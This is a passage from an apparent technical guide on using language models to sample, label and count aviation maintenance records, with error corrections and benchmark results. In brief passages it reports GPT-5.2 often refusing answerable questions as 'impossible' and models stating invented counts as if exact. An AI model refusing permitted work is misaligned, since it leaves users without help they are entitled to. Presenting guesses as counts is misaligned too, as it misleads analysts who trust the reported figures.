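Because the model has read every record once, its answer can include a theme spread over hundreds of them, which makes the method attractive for an overview. Edge and colleagues found it more comprehensive than retrieval, but *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that it generally does worse when testers know the right answers and can check against them.

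Rare links can disappear at several points. The model may not extract them, which *A2RAG* (2026) calls "extraction loss". Edge and colleagues found that GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many references from 600-token pieces of text as from 2,400-token pieces. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) attributes many missing links to short and incomplete model outputs. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), the graphs contained only about 66 per cent of the items that test questions asked for.

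Summarising removes more. Software gives the model the best-connected points first and stops at the length limit, so a part that only one mechanic mentioned may be left out. Dividing the graph also cuts links between communities, as *OMD-GraphRAG* (2026) points out. If a chafed wire once disabled a hydraulic pump, the wire may end up in an electrical community and the pump in a hydraulic one, with the connection in neither summary. In one of the tests by Edge and colleagues, the top-level summaries were 2.6 per cent as long as the source text. At that ratio, a 17-word OMIn record would contribute less than half a word. The lowest-level summaries were 74 per cent as long as the source and are a better choice for anything unusual.

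Ai and colleagues use software to prune the links between points in the graph. In each connected part of the graph, it keeps only enough links to connect all the points, choosing the heaviest links that do so. Suppose "pump failure" has a link of weight 20 to "worn seal" and one of weight 9 to "fluid loss", and a single record links "worn seal" to "fluid loss". The software drops the link from the single record because the two heavier ones already connect all three points. It would keep a link of weight 1 if that were the only connection between two groups of points.

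The losses depend heavily on what the model receives. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* checked whether the text passed to the model contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. On one question set, the answer was present in 39 per cent of cases with the graph's links alone, 70 per cent with links and source text, and 89 per cent with community summaries, the same as plain retrieval. Summaries can therefore preserve most of the facts people ask about, but this result is weak evidence about a fault that appears in one record out of thousands. Analysts can test a graph by drawing 50 records at random and checking whether the fault in each record appears in the graph. If 40 do, the graph covers about 80 per cent of the records' faults, with a likely range of roughly 66 to 90 per cent. Storing record numbers with the links also lets the model retrieve the original text.

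### Which method to use

The model should read every record by default when the analysis involves counts, rankings or rare faults, because this is now cheap. The roughly 89,000 ASRS narratives mentioned earlier total about 16 million tokens. Sending them one at a time with 300 tokens of instructions each brings the input to about 43 million tokens, which would cost $43 at an illustrative price of $1 per million, plus the cost of the output. A sample still makes sense when people have to check every label by hand, or when confidential records have to stay on a small local computer.

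Even reading every record in one pass does not suit every question. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) distinguish tasks by how the work grows with the collection. Counting records under a fixed list of labels requires looking at each record once. Finding every pair of records that contradict each other can require comparing all the pairs, or 4,950 comparisons for 100 records and nearly 3.8 million for OMIn. Singhal and colleagues trained a small model on 22 tasks of these kinds. As the text lengthened from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks that require looking at each item once, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on the others. An analyst looking for repeat faults can reduce the work by grouping the records first. If OMIn's records came evenly from 100 aircraft, comparing only those from the same aircraft would take about 36,000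 comparisons, but would miss any link between aircraft.

To draw a stratified sample, an analyst divides the records into groups, such as aircraft types, and takes a set number from each. This is the right choice when a small group matters. For example, an airline might have 1,800 records from jets and 200 from turboprops. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 10 turboprop records, so the analyst draws 50 from each group and finds leaks in 10 of the jet records and 20 of the turboprop records. Leaks therefore appear in 30 per cent of the sample, but weighting each group by its share of all the records gives an estimate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22 per cent for the whole set. A model that receives the 100 texts without these weights will probably report 30 per cent.

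A keyword screen is quick and works well for a fault with a distinctive name. It can miss records with unexpected wording, but the analyst can estimate how many by sampling the rejected records. Suppose a screen keeps 300 of OMIn's records, of which 150 are relevant, and a random sample of 200 from the 2,448 rejected records contains 4 more relevant ones. The screen has then missed about 49 relevant records (4/200 × 2,448) and found about 75 per cent of the total. Because this estimate rests on only 4 cases, the number missed could be from about 15 to 120, and the share found could be as low as 55 per cent or as high as 90. The analyst can also read those 4 records to find words to add to the screen.

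Retrieval is best for finding examples, such as records of how other mechanics fixed a similar leak, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no such records exist.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness | Coverage figure to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Shares of common faults | Misses rare faults | Sample size, set size, and how many cases an absence still allows |
| Stratified sample | Comparing small groups with large ones | Wrong totals without weights | Number sampled and total number in each group |
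| Keyword screen | Faults with distinctive names | Misses unusual wording | Estimated share of relevant records found, with its range |
| Retrieval | Examples and precedents | Cannot support counts or shares | *k*, and the number of different records the model received |
| Community summaries | An overview of themes | Can lose rare links | Share of randomly checked records whose fault is in the graph |
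| Full reading | Counts, rankings and rare faults | Cost, and errors in long texts | Records sent, and records that failed or were cut short |

Whatever the selection method, the analyst should also state the size of the original archive, the filters applied, the number of records left after each filter, and the number the model read. For a random sample of 500 from OMIn, this statement would be enough: "The FAA archive held over 210,000 records for 1975 to 2022. We kept the 2,748 that had a narrative and one of eight maintenance-related codes, and the model read a random 500 of those. A fault we did not find could still be present in about 15 of the 2,748, and we did not check the records we excluded."

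## Coding each record and correcting for labelling errors

After the analyst chooses the records, the model has to assign each one a category that a program can count. An engineer might give the model the failure modes in ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability data. The model would then label "too hot" as "Overheating" and "spraying out slurry" as "Leaking".

Early attempts produced inconsistent and invented labels. Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li (2023), in *Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification*, first prompted GPT-3.5 for a failure mode without giving it a list. It returned "Leakage" for some observations and "Leaking" for others, which a program would count as two different faults. When it could not assign a failure mode, it returned "N/A", "None" or "Insufficient information". When given a list, it mostly used the listed labels but still invented some, such as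 "Fail to open" for the observation "sticking shu". Current software can prevent invented labels by restricting a model to the list, but the model can still choose the wrong label.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 on F1. For labels, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + wrong labels + missed labels)

Training on 502 labelled examples raised the score to 0.81, although the test had only 62 observations. Much of the gain came from the 17 observations in one category, "Minor in-service problems", where F1 rose from 0.11 to 1. Convention determines which problems count as minor, so the untrained model probably lacked the coding rules more than it lacked engineering knowledge. A prompt should therefore define each category, not just name it.

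### How well models code aviation text

Mealey and colleagues tested sixteen ready-made language tools on 100 hand-annotated OMIn records. One task was to find the important items in each record, such as parts, failures and phases of flight. In the record about the latched cargo door, the annotators marked five items, including "cargo door" and "takeoff". A tool called flair found only the name of a village and the surname "Bowen". The best of the four tools tested on this task had an F1 of 0.27 when only exact matches to the annotators' wording counted, and it labelled everything it found as an organisation. Flair scores 0.94 on a standard set of news articles, but it scored 0.42 on the FAA records even when the researchers counted only the kinds of name it was trained to find.

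Another task was to link items, such as a brake to its aircraft. About 98 per cent of the links from one version of a tool called PL-Marker were accurate, but it found links in only 10 per cent of the records. REBEL found links in 99 per cent of the records, but only 30 per cent of the links checked had the right meaning. An analyst who checked only the links PL-Marker produced would not see how many records it had missed.

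These results are mostly of historical interest. The researchers wanted tools that could run on an organisation's own computers, so they excluded models with more than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the sixteen tools were specialised programs of an older kind.

Small models still do badly at extracting concepts from accident narratives. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 narratives from the National Transportation Safety Board. The model had to list the concepts in eight categories, such as hazards and technical factors, and quote the supporting text. Three aviation reviewers had agreed on 3,763 concepts. With no worked example in the prompt, the model gave usable output for only 71 narratives. Its best F1 was 0.32, with four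 examples. It found 23 per cent of the reviewers' concepts, 56 per cent of those it listed were correct, and about 40 per cent of its quotations did not appear word for word in the narrative.

Technical factors matter most for maintenance, but SmolLM2 found at most 3 of the 154 with any of the four prompts. A somewhat larger model, Qwen3-8B, did much better on 35 of the narratives, with an F1 of 0.51 against SmolLM2's 0.36 when both were given one example. The 35 narratives were not chosen at random, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that SmolLM2's scores are a poor guide to how larger models perform.

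*LogSyn* used GPT-4 or Gemini to sort MaintNet's 6,169 entries into eight categories, and 90 per cent of the labels matched the reference. That figure is less impressive because one category, seals and gaskets, holds 3,454 of the entries, so a program that put every entry there would be right 56 per cent of the time. The average F1 across the categories, which gives each the same weight, was 0.76. An error rate of 10 per cent also means about 600 wrong labels. The two smallest categories, ignition and fuel, hold only 126 entries between them, and if 50 of the wrong labels fell in the fuel category, they would double its size.

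The reference labels in *LogSyn* were not independent, because Gemini wrote them and the researchers corrected those they thought were wrong. This probably makes the labelling look more accurate than it was. A model judge rated the categories 4.8 out of 5 for relevance on average, and a reader could hardly have told from that score that one label in ten was wrong.

Classifiers often label rare categories poorly. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) cites one remedy, in which a language model writes extra examples of them to train a classifier. On offshore wind-turbine records, this gave an average F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the best method that only rebalanced the existing examples.

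A model's confidence can also show which labels need checking. Scott, Steringa and colleagues (2025), in *Automated aircraft defect risk analysis utilising maintenance and pilot reports*, trained models to predict whether a defect would seriously delay or cancel a flight. The models were right 72 per cent of the time overall and 90 per cent when they were confident. It makes sense to have a person check the uncertain records. Leaving them out would distort the counts, because some faults are harder to recognise than others.

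Newer models know a good deal about aviation. On *Pre-Flight* (2026), a set of 300 questions on aviation operations, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 per cent, the highest of 44 models in June 2026. Experts would score about 95 per cent, by an informal estimate. Stronger models have come out since. But the test measures knowledge, and a model that knows what a shaft seal does can still misapply an airline's definition of a leak. Published scores are also hard to transfer because, as Ihshaish and colleagues point out, most tests use public safety reports, which differ in kind from airlines' maintenance records. An airline therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own records.

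### A false rise in pump leaks

Suppose an airline has 10,000 records a year, of which 100 concern pump leaks. The model has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it finds 90 of them. Its specificity is 0.95, so it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 records, which is 495. It flags 585 records in total, 85 per cent of them wrongly. Its labels are still correct for 95 per cent of all records, compared with 99 per cent for a model that never flagged anything.

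Suppose that specificity was 0.97 the year before. The model would have flagged 90 real leaks and 297 records with no leak that year, 387 in total. Leaks would then seem to have risen by 51 per cent, even though nothing about the pumps had changed.

| | Year before | This year |
|---|---|---|
| True leaks in 10,000 records | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Real leaks flagged | 90 | 90 |
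| Other records flagged | 297 | 495 |
| Total flagged | 387 | 585 |

Specificity can fall if the supplier updates the model or somebody edits the prompt. It can also fall when the model stays the same, for example if mechanics start ending their entries with "no leaks noted".

If the analyst knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true share. The share of records that the model flags is made up of real leaks and false ones:

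apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate for this year is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1 per cent. For the year before, it is 0.0087 / 0.87, also 1 per cent, so the rise disappears. The correction gives the right total but does not show which of the 585 records are real leaks.

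When a fault is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity entered. If the analyst enters 0.96 for this year instead of 0.95, the formula gives 215 leaks instead of 100, and if the analyst enters 0.94, it gives a negative number. Even a reference sample containing 1,000 records without leaks would measure a specificity of 0.95 only to within about 1.4 percentage points. The formula is much less sensitive to such errors when a fault is common. If 20 per cent of the records concerned leaks, entering 0.96 instead of 0.95 would only raise the estimate to 21 per cent.

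Running the same model and prompt on both years is sensible, but the counts still need correcting. If specificity stays at 0.95 and true leaks double from 100 to 200, the model flags 670 records instead of 585, an apparent rise of only 15 per cent.

### Why accurate labels can give wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. People had already labelled the texts. Eighteen models, including GPT-4o, then labelled the same texts under several prompts, producing 13 million labels.

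The researchers used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another. They ran each test with the human labels and again with the model's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to produce one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction.

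When the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26 per cent of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it in 32 per cent of cases and reversed it in 4 per cent. The average error rate across the two situations was 31 per cent, and it reached 50 per cent for the smallest models. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41 per cent on average.

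High accuracy did not prevent these errors. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) likewise warns that labelling errors can bias later analysis even when accuracy is above 90 per cent. An overall score does not show where the errors fall. If mechanics at one base write "no leaks noted" and those at another do not, specificity might be 0.95 at the first base and 0.97 at the second. The model would then flag 51 per cent more leaks at the first base, by the same arithmetic as before. Baumann and colleagues found that for several tasks and models, the models' errors did more damage than the same number of random errors would have. Conclusions were least reliable when the difference was close to the threshold of statistical significance.

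An analyst can also find whatever they hope to find through the choice of prompt. In 94 per cent of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 per cent. An analyst should therefore choose the prompt by its accuracy on a reference sample, before seeing how it affects the comparison of interest.

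The 31 per cent figure does not predict the rate for maintenance records, because the models are now old and political ideology is harder to judge than a leaking seal. The error rate varied widely between tasks and was as low as 5 per cent for recognising humour. With a strict significance threshold, some tiny differences also lead to opposite conclusions. But errors spread unevenly between two fleets would distort a comparison of them in the same way.

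Baumann and colleagues also tried using a small number of expert labels without any model labels. With 100 expert labels, false differences appeared about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 38 per cent when they used the full set of model labels, which could cover thousands of texts, without a correction. Part of this gap arises because a small sample seldom shows a significant difference, whether real or false. Random labels produced false differences only 8 per cent of the time, but missed 93 per cent of the real ones. The overall error rate is a fairer comparison. Using 1,000 expert labels alone reduced it to about 20 per cent, which was better on average than any method that used a model. Adding labels from a strong model helped when experts could label only very few texts.

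### Combining expert and model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the model's labels for every record and a random sample of expert labels to correct them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains the principle. The analyst takes the model's average over all the records and adds the average difference between expert and model in the sample:

estimate = model's share in all records + (experts' share in sample − model's share in sample)

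Suppose the model flags 22 per cent of 10,000 records as leaks. In a random sample of 500, it flags 23 per cent and experts find 21 per cent. The corrected estimate is 22 + (21 − 23) = 20 per cent. The experts' labels alone would have given 21 per cent, but the model flagged a higher share of the sample than of all the records, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many leaks.

With a true share of 20 per cent and the error rates used above (sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95), this method reduces the typical margin of error from 3.4 to 2.1 percentage points. To get the same margin without the model, the experts would have to label more than 1,200 records instead of 500.

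The method can make the estimate less precise when a fault is rare. In the example with 100 leaks in 10,000 records, the model and the experts would disagree on 505 records, five times the number of leaks. A sample of 500 expert labels alone gives a margin of error of about 0.85 percentage points, and the correction widens it to 1.9. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight. With the best weight here, about 0.15, the margin is 0.79 points, so the model's labels add very little precision.

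For a rare fault, it is better to sample flagged and unflagged records separately for the experts to read. An analyst could draw 250 of the 585 flagged records and 250 of the 9,415 others. If 38 of the 250 flagged records describe real leaks, the flagged group contains about 585 × 38/250 = 89 leaks, give or take 20. The missed leaks are harder to estimate. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged records describe leaks, so a sample of 250 would contain none about three times in four, and finding none would still be consistent with up to about 110 missed leaks.

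Design-based supervised learning extends this approach to comparisons and trends. Every record must have a known, nonzero chance of selection for expert labelling so that the analyst can weight the labels properly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that this method and prediction-powered inference both rely on how the analyst drew the sample, not on assumptions about the model's errors. Both methods therefore work even with a poor model, but each new application needs new expert labels.

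A second model cannot replace those labels. According to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), different models often make highly correlated errors, so two models can agree on the same wrong label.

In tests by Baumann and colleagues, one correction method brought false differences down to the intended 5 per cent with only 100 expert labels. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points, than analyses that simply mixed expert and model labels. For an airline, missing a real rise in leaks may be worse than investigating a false one, so it should decide which error would be worse before choosing a method.

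The calculations are not difficult. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for them, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping the probability the model gives to each category, instead of only its first choice, can make the corrected estimates more precise.

### People disagree too

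All of these methods treat the experts' labels as the truth, but experts often disagree. Stewart and colleagues note that coders each have their own idea of how the machine works, and that training and motivation affect how carefully they code.

Nanyonga and colleagues compared their three reviewers' original annotations for 232 narratives. All three reviewers agreed on whether a narrative contained any technical factor in 91 per cent of cases, but they agreed on whether it contained any environmental factor in only 59 per cent. Their agreement on technical factors suggests that a vague category was not the reason SmolLM2 failed there. The other 68 narratives were unusable for this comparison, 57 of them because one reviewer's annotations had the wrong case number. Revising the answer key increased the number of concepts in it from 2,990 to 3,763, and the number of links between concepts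 from 248 to 467.

Disagreements like these can change a failure rate severalfold. In *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs using Large Language Models*, Malyi, Shek and Biscaya (2025) report that different groups of experts working from the same wind-turbine data derived failure rates that differed by more than 300 per cent. If that is relative to the lower figure, one group's rate was over four times another's. Their source is *Impact of using text classifiers for standardising maintenance data of wind turbines* (2024), by Walgern, Beckh and colleagues, who also compared manual labels with those of automatic classifiers and concluded that both were uncertain. The classifiers did well on particular datasets but did not work reliably on data from other wind farms.

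In a 2016 article on maintenance work orders in general, also cited by Malyi and colleagues, Hodkiewicz and Ho found that the choice of data-cleaning method could change a component's characteristic life by a factor of three. Characteristic life is the age by which about 63 per cent of such parts have failed. Suppose, for example, that mechanics removed nine pumps in 30,000 flight hours, six of them on schedule and still working. Counting every removal as a failure gives one failure per 3,333 hours, while counting only the three real failures gives one per 10,000.

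This is a good argument for using models, because the experts an airline could hire instead also make mistakes. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites several studies in which models matched or outperformed paid online workers on fairly objective labelling tasks. A model also applies the same written definition to every record, although Stewart and colleagues still got slightly different answers when they repeated a run. Where experts often disagree, a model's disagreement with one expert is weak evidence that the model is wrong. But the airline still needs to know which definition of a leak the model applies and whether that definition suits the decision.

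### Building a reference sample

The experts should first write down their rules for what counts. For pump leaks, they need to decide whether a damp fitting is a leak and what to do with an entry that reports fluid but not its source. Nanyonga and colleagues used 30 trial narratives to settle such rules, then left those narratives out of the test. An airline should also leave out any records it used as examples in the prompt or to choose between prompts, since the model tends to do better on those.

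The sample should be random and come from the same archive as the records under study, with enough records from each year, base or fleet being compared. In the pump example, using a single specificity for both years would have hidden the problem. Nanyonga and colleagues divided their narratives by length before sampling, which was useful because SmolLM2's best F1 was 0.44 on short narratives and only 0.25 on long ones.

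At least two experts should label each record separately and without seeing the model's label, because people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. The airline should keep the experts' original labels so it can measure how often they disagreed. The experts can then discuss the differences and settle the final labels before anyone scores the model.

Records on which the coders still disagree should stay in the sample, marked as uncertain. Baumann and colleagues removed such texts to get a clean comparison, but an airline's model has to label the difficult records too. Scoring the model twice, with the uncertain records counted one way and then the other, shows how much they affect the result.

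The sample must also contain enough real cases. A random 500 of the airline's 10,000 records would include only about five pump leaks. If the model found four of them, its sensitivity could be from 28 to 99 per cent. To find more of the leaks the model missed, the analyst can search the unflagged records for words such as "leak", "fluid" and "seep". If 400 of the 9,415 unflagged records contain one of these words, including 8 of the 10 missed leaks, a random 250 of those 400 would include about five missed leaks. A random 250 of all the unflagged records would usually include none. The analyst still needs to sample some of the remaining 9,015 records, and must weight the results from each group by its size.

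## Counting events and reporting trends

Once every record has a label, a program can count the labels without error. Giving a model all the unlabeled records and asking how many leaks there were each year is quicker. The model will usually give a definite number, but it may have produced that number without counting.

### When a stated number is an estimate

*OpenQlaw* (Pandey, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model counts the items on a list. An image model listed the flakes of very thin material it found in microscope photographs, and a second model had to count the flakes on each list. In a pilot of 60 trials, the second model's count matched the list six times. For one list of 97 flakes, it reported 100. Forty-three per cent of its answers were multiples of five, about twice the share expected by chance.

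In a larger test on 228 photographs, the model gave the exact number in 40 per cent of trials when it read the list as ordinary text. Converting the list into a structured record beforehand raised this only to 42 per cent. When the model could call a small counting function, it was right in all 684 trials. Without the function, accuracy fell quickly as the lists grew. With ordinary text, it was 31 per cent for lists of 16 to 20 items and 4 per cent for lists of 51 to 80. The model's answers for the longer lists were typically about 5 per cent too low. An error of that size would hardly affect a ranking of common faults, but it could hide a rise from 60 leaks to 63.

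This was one model of moderate size, and a stronger one would probably miscount less often. A number may be an estimate if it is suspiciously round, if the subtotals do not add up to the total, or if the total changes when the analyst shuffles the records and asks again.

### Oolong

Counting faults in a log also requires deciding what each entry is about. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests both tasks together. It joins short texts, such as text messages and film reviews, into one long document. Each text has a date and a user number but no label, so a model has to work out the categories before it can answer.

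Counting questions are about which category is most common or how many texts belong to a category. User questions add a condition about who wrote the texts, similar to an engineer asking which aircraft had the most leaks. Timeline questions compare, for example, how common a category was before and after a date. Timeline questions were consistently the hardest, which suggests that trend analysis may be especially prone to error.

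Most answers are simply right or wrong, but a number earns partial credit:

score = 0.75^|true number − answer|

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by five scores 0.24. This rule penalizes small relative errors heavily when totals are large, because answering 405 instead of 400 loses as much credit as answering 10 instead of 5. An answer with a low score can therefore still be useful.

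Scores out of 100 fell steeply as the documents grew:

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

The MaintNet log, at about 77,000 tokens, would fall between the last two columns. Although it fits easily in these models' context windows, they might not count its faults reliably.

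Bertsch and colleagues also gave four models the correct label for every text, so the models only had to find the relevant texts and add them up. Scores rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in the adding up. But the researchers had chosen easy categories and removed texts that two weaker models both mislabelled. Correct labels would probably help more with aircraft records, where experts disagree about what counts as a leak.

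GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5 largely because it often refused to answer, saying the task was impossible. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32 per cent of the questions and got 53 per cent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 45 per cent right. GPT-5 therefore answered about 46 per cent of all the questions wrongly, compared with about 15 per cent for GPT-5.2. An airline might reasonably prefer GPT-5.2 despite its lower score. Other models ran out of tokens while reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45 per cent of the questions at that length, a failure that users can easily recognise.

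The second half of Oolong uses transcripts of a televised Dungeons & Dragons game, with questions such as how many times a player rolled the dice. Fans had counted the rolls by hand. The players may discuss one roll over many lines or undo it later, so a model must recognise when several mentions refer to one event. Maintenance records pose the same problem when a pilot, a technician and a workshop all write about one fault. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on single transcripts of about 55,000 tokens and 36.5 on sets of three. The researchers then replaced the full text with a keyword search and the ability to run code, for up to five steps. GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on one transcript and 18 lower on two; running code is little help if the search misses the events.

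### CorpusQA

The benchmark by Lu and colleagues uses similar questions about longer documents, such as how many companies earned more from one activity than from another. Their method for producing the correct answers is as useful to an analyst as the scores. For some of the document sets, three models repeatedly extracted the same facts from each document, and the researchers kept a value only if a clear majority of the readings agreed. They then put the values in a table and calculated each answer with a database query. People checked 1,000 extractions in each of two subject areas and agreed with 94 per cent in one and 99 per cent in the other. A second group of checkers agreed with the models in every disputed case.

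The tested models had to answer from the documents themselves. GPT-5 got 82 per cent right with up to 128,000 tokens, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which, as noted earlier, fell to 51 per cent at a million tokens. The researchers also had Gemini read the documents in pieces and carry notes forward. This scored 68 per cent on the smallest sets, 45 per cent at a million tokens and 11 per cent at ten million, where retrieval scored about 1 per cent. The notes helped when the documents were too long to read at once, but they lost information that a table would have kept.

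A human expert tried 12 questions at each length and answered nine correctly on the smallest sets and six at a million tokens. At four million tokens, the expert could not finish any question within the 90-minute limit. Careful reading by people is therefore not a practical alternative for a large archive.

### What current models and agents can do

The leading models in both benchmarks date from 2025. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on Oolong questions, and the model's score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000. There were only 30 questions at each length, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall fall is large.

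The best models of late 2026 almost always find individual passages in long texts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test with eight target passages in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Combining evidence is harder. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which uses long, fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 43.9 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41.7 per cent. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test on professional spreadsheets, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of 20 configurations, at 38.3 per cent. Both tests require much more than counting, so they do not measure how often these models miscount, but the low scores mean that a finished analysis from a current model still needs checking.

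Splitting up the text and counting with code gives much better results. Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, tested an agent that writes a script to hand each entry, or small group of entries, to a separate copy of the model and then combines the results. On 199 Oolong questions of up to four million tokens, GPT-5 scored 59 per cent when given the full text, 72 per cent as an ordinary coding agent and 81 per cent with the separate copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 90 per cent with the same design. Scores remained among the lowest on questions with numerical answers, at 69 per cent for GPT-5, partly because Oolong's scoring penalises counts that are off by one.

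Splitting work into small pieces seems to sacrifice little accuracy, even with strong models. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of tasks when they kept their contexts short. They also estimated that three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

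Agents do not always split the work sensibly. Sandlund let Claude Opus 4.6 choose how to delegate, and it overcounted on a 100-question test that cost over $300. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports similar trouble with redundant calls in two open models. For a log of short entries, an analyst can avoid the problem by writing the loop in advance, so that the program sends each record once and the model does not decide how to divide them.

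More reasoning can help an agent that has the right tools. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in company databases, Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall. It gained 17 points when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium, then 6 and 4 points with further increases. Bertsch and colleagues tested the small model GPT-5 nano without such tools and found that raising its reasoning effort made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

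### Two procedures on twelve records

Suppose an airline wants to know whether leaks from its hydraulic pumps have increased. It has six records from each of two years, and its aircraft flew the same number of hours each year.

| No. | Year | Record | Leak? | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | HYD PUMP LEAKING AT SHAFT SEAL | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | PUMP PRESSURE LOW, FILTER CLOGGED | no | no |
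| 3 | 1 | FLUID UNDER L/H PUMP, SEAL WORN | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1 | PUMP NOISY ON START | no | no |
| 5 | 1 | SEEPAGE AT PUMP FITTING | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1 | PUMP REPLACED ON SCHEDULE | no | no |
| 7 | 2 | PUMP SEAL LEAKING | yes | yes |
| 8 | 2 | R/H PUMP WET, SEAL REPLACED | yes | yes |
| 9 | 2 | PUMP OVERHEAT LIGHT ON | no | no |
| 10 | 2 | PUMP CHANGED, LEAK CHECK GOOD | no | yes |
| 11 | 2 | PUMP WIRING CHAFED | no | no |
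| 12 | 2 | DRIP FROM PUMP IN FLIGHT | yes | yes |

There were three pump leaks in each year, so there was no increase. If an analyst pastes in the records and asks for the trend, a model might answer, "Pump leaks are increasingly common, rising from 2 to 5." Three errors together could produce this answer. The model could miss record 5, leaving two leaks in the first year. It could count record 10 as a leak, although the mechanic had checked for leaks and found none, making four in the second year. It could then miscount those four as five. A current model would probably avoid these mistakes with twelve records, but they are much harder to avoid or notice in twelve thousand.

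In the second procedure, a program sends the model one record at a time with a definition of a leak, and stores each label beside the record's number. It checks that all twelve records have labels, then counts the leaks by year. No record can be skipped unnoticed, and the addition is exact. But the model still mislabels record 10, so the program reports a rise from 3 leaks to 4.

That error is now much easier to find, because the analyst can reread the four records behind the second year's figure. The airline still needs a reference sample to find leaks that the model missed or to detect a change in its error rates between the years.

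A program can also produce an exact count of the wrong thing. *ScalableRAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a model writes text-matching rules and a program counts every document that fits. On questions about 50 hotels, it scored 71.7 out of 100, compared with 31.5 for an agent that used ordinary retrieval. The researchers point out that the count is exact for the rule as written, but the rule may not match the intended question. Lumer and Paul likewise found that coding agents tend to search for simple text patterns instead of reading. In the twelve records, a search for LEAK finds one record in the first year and two in the second. That looks like a doubling, but the search misses four of the six leaks and counts the clean leak check.

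In the study by Pandey and colleagues, the counting function never made an arithmetic error, but in 12 of 60 live trials the model applied it to a shorter list than the question asked about. The analyst should therefore read the rule for what is counted, as well as the result.

An analysis can count every record even when the model can read only some of them. The system in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) takes exact counts from a table with one row for each of 26.5 million documents, and reads text only from a sample of one in 13. An airline could likewise count coded fields, such as aircraft type, over the whole archive and read a sample of entries to find out what they describe.

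### Small counts

A correct count can still mislead if it is small. Suppose the airline had 4 leaks in one year and 8 in the next, again with equal flying. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the 12 leaks was equally likely to fall in either year, like heads or tails in 12 tosses of a coin. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* leaks fall in the second year is:

P(*k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

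Here *p* is the second year's share of the flight hours, which is 0.5. The chances of all splits at least as uneven as 4 and 8, in either direction, add up to 39 per cent. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that anything changed.

The same method gives a 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two rates, meaning the range of true ratios that fit the counts reasonably well:

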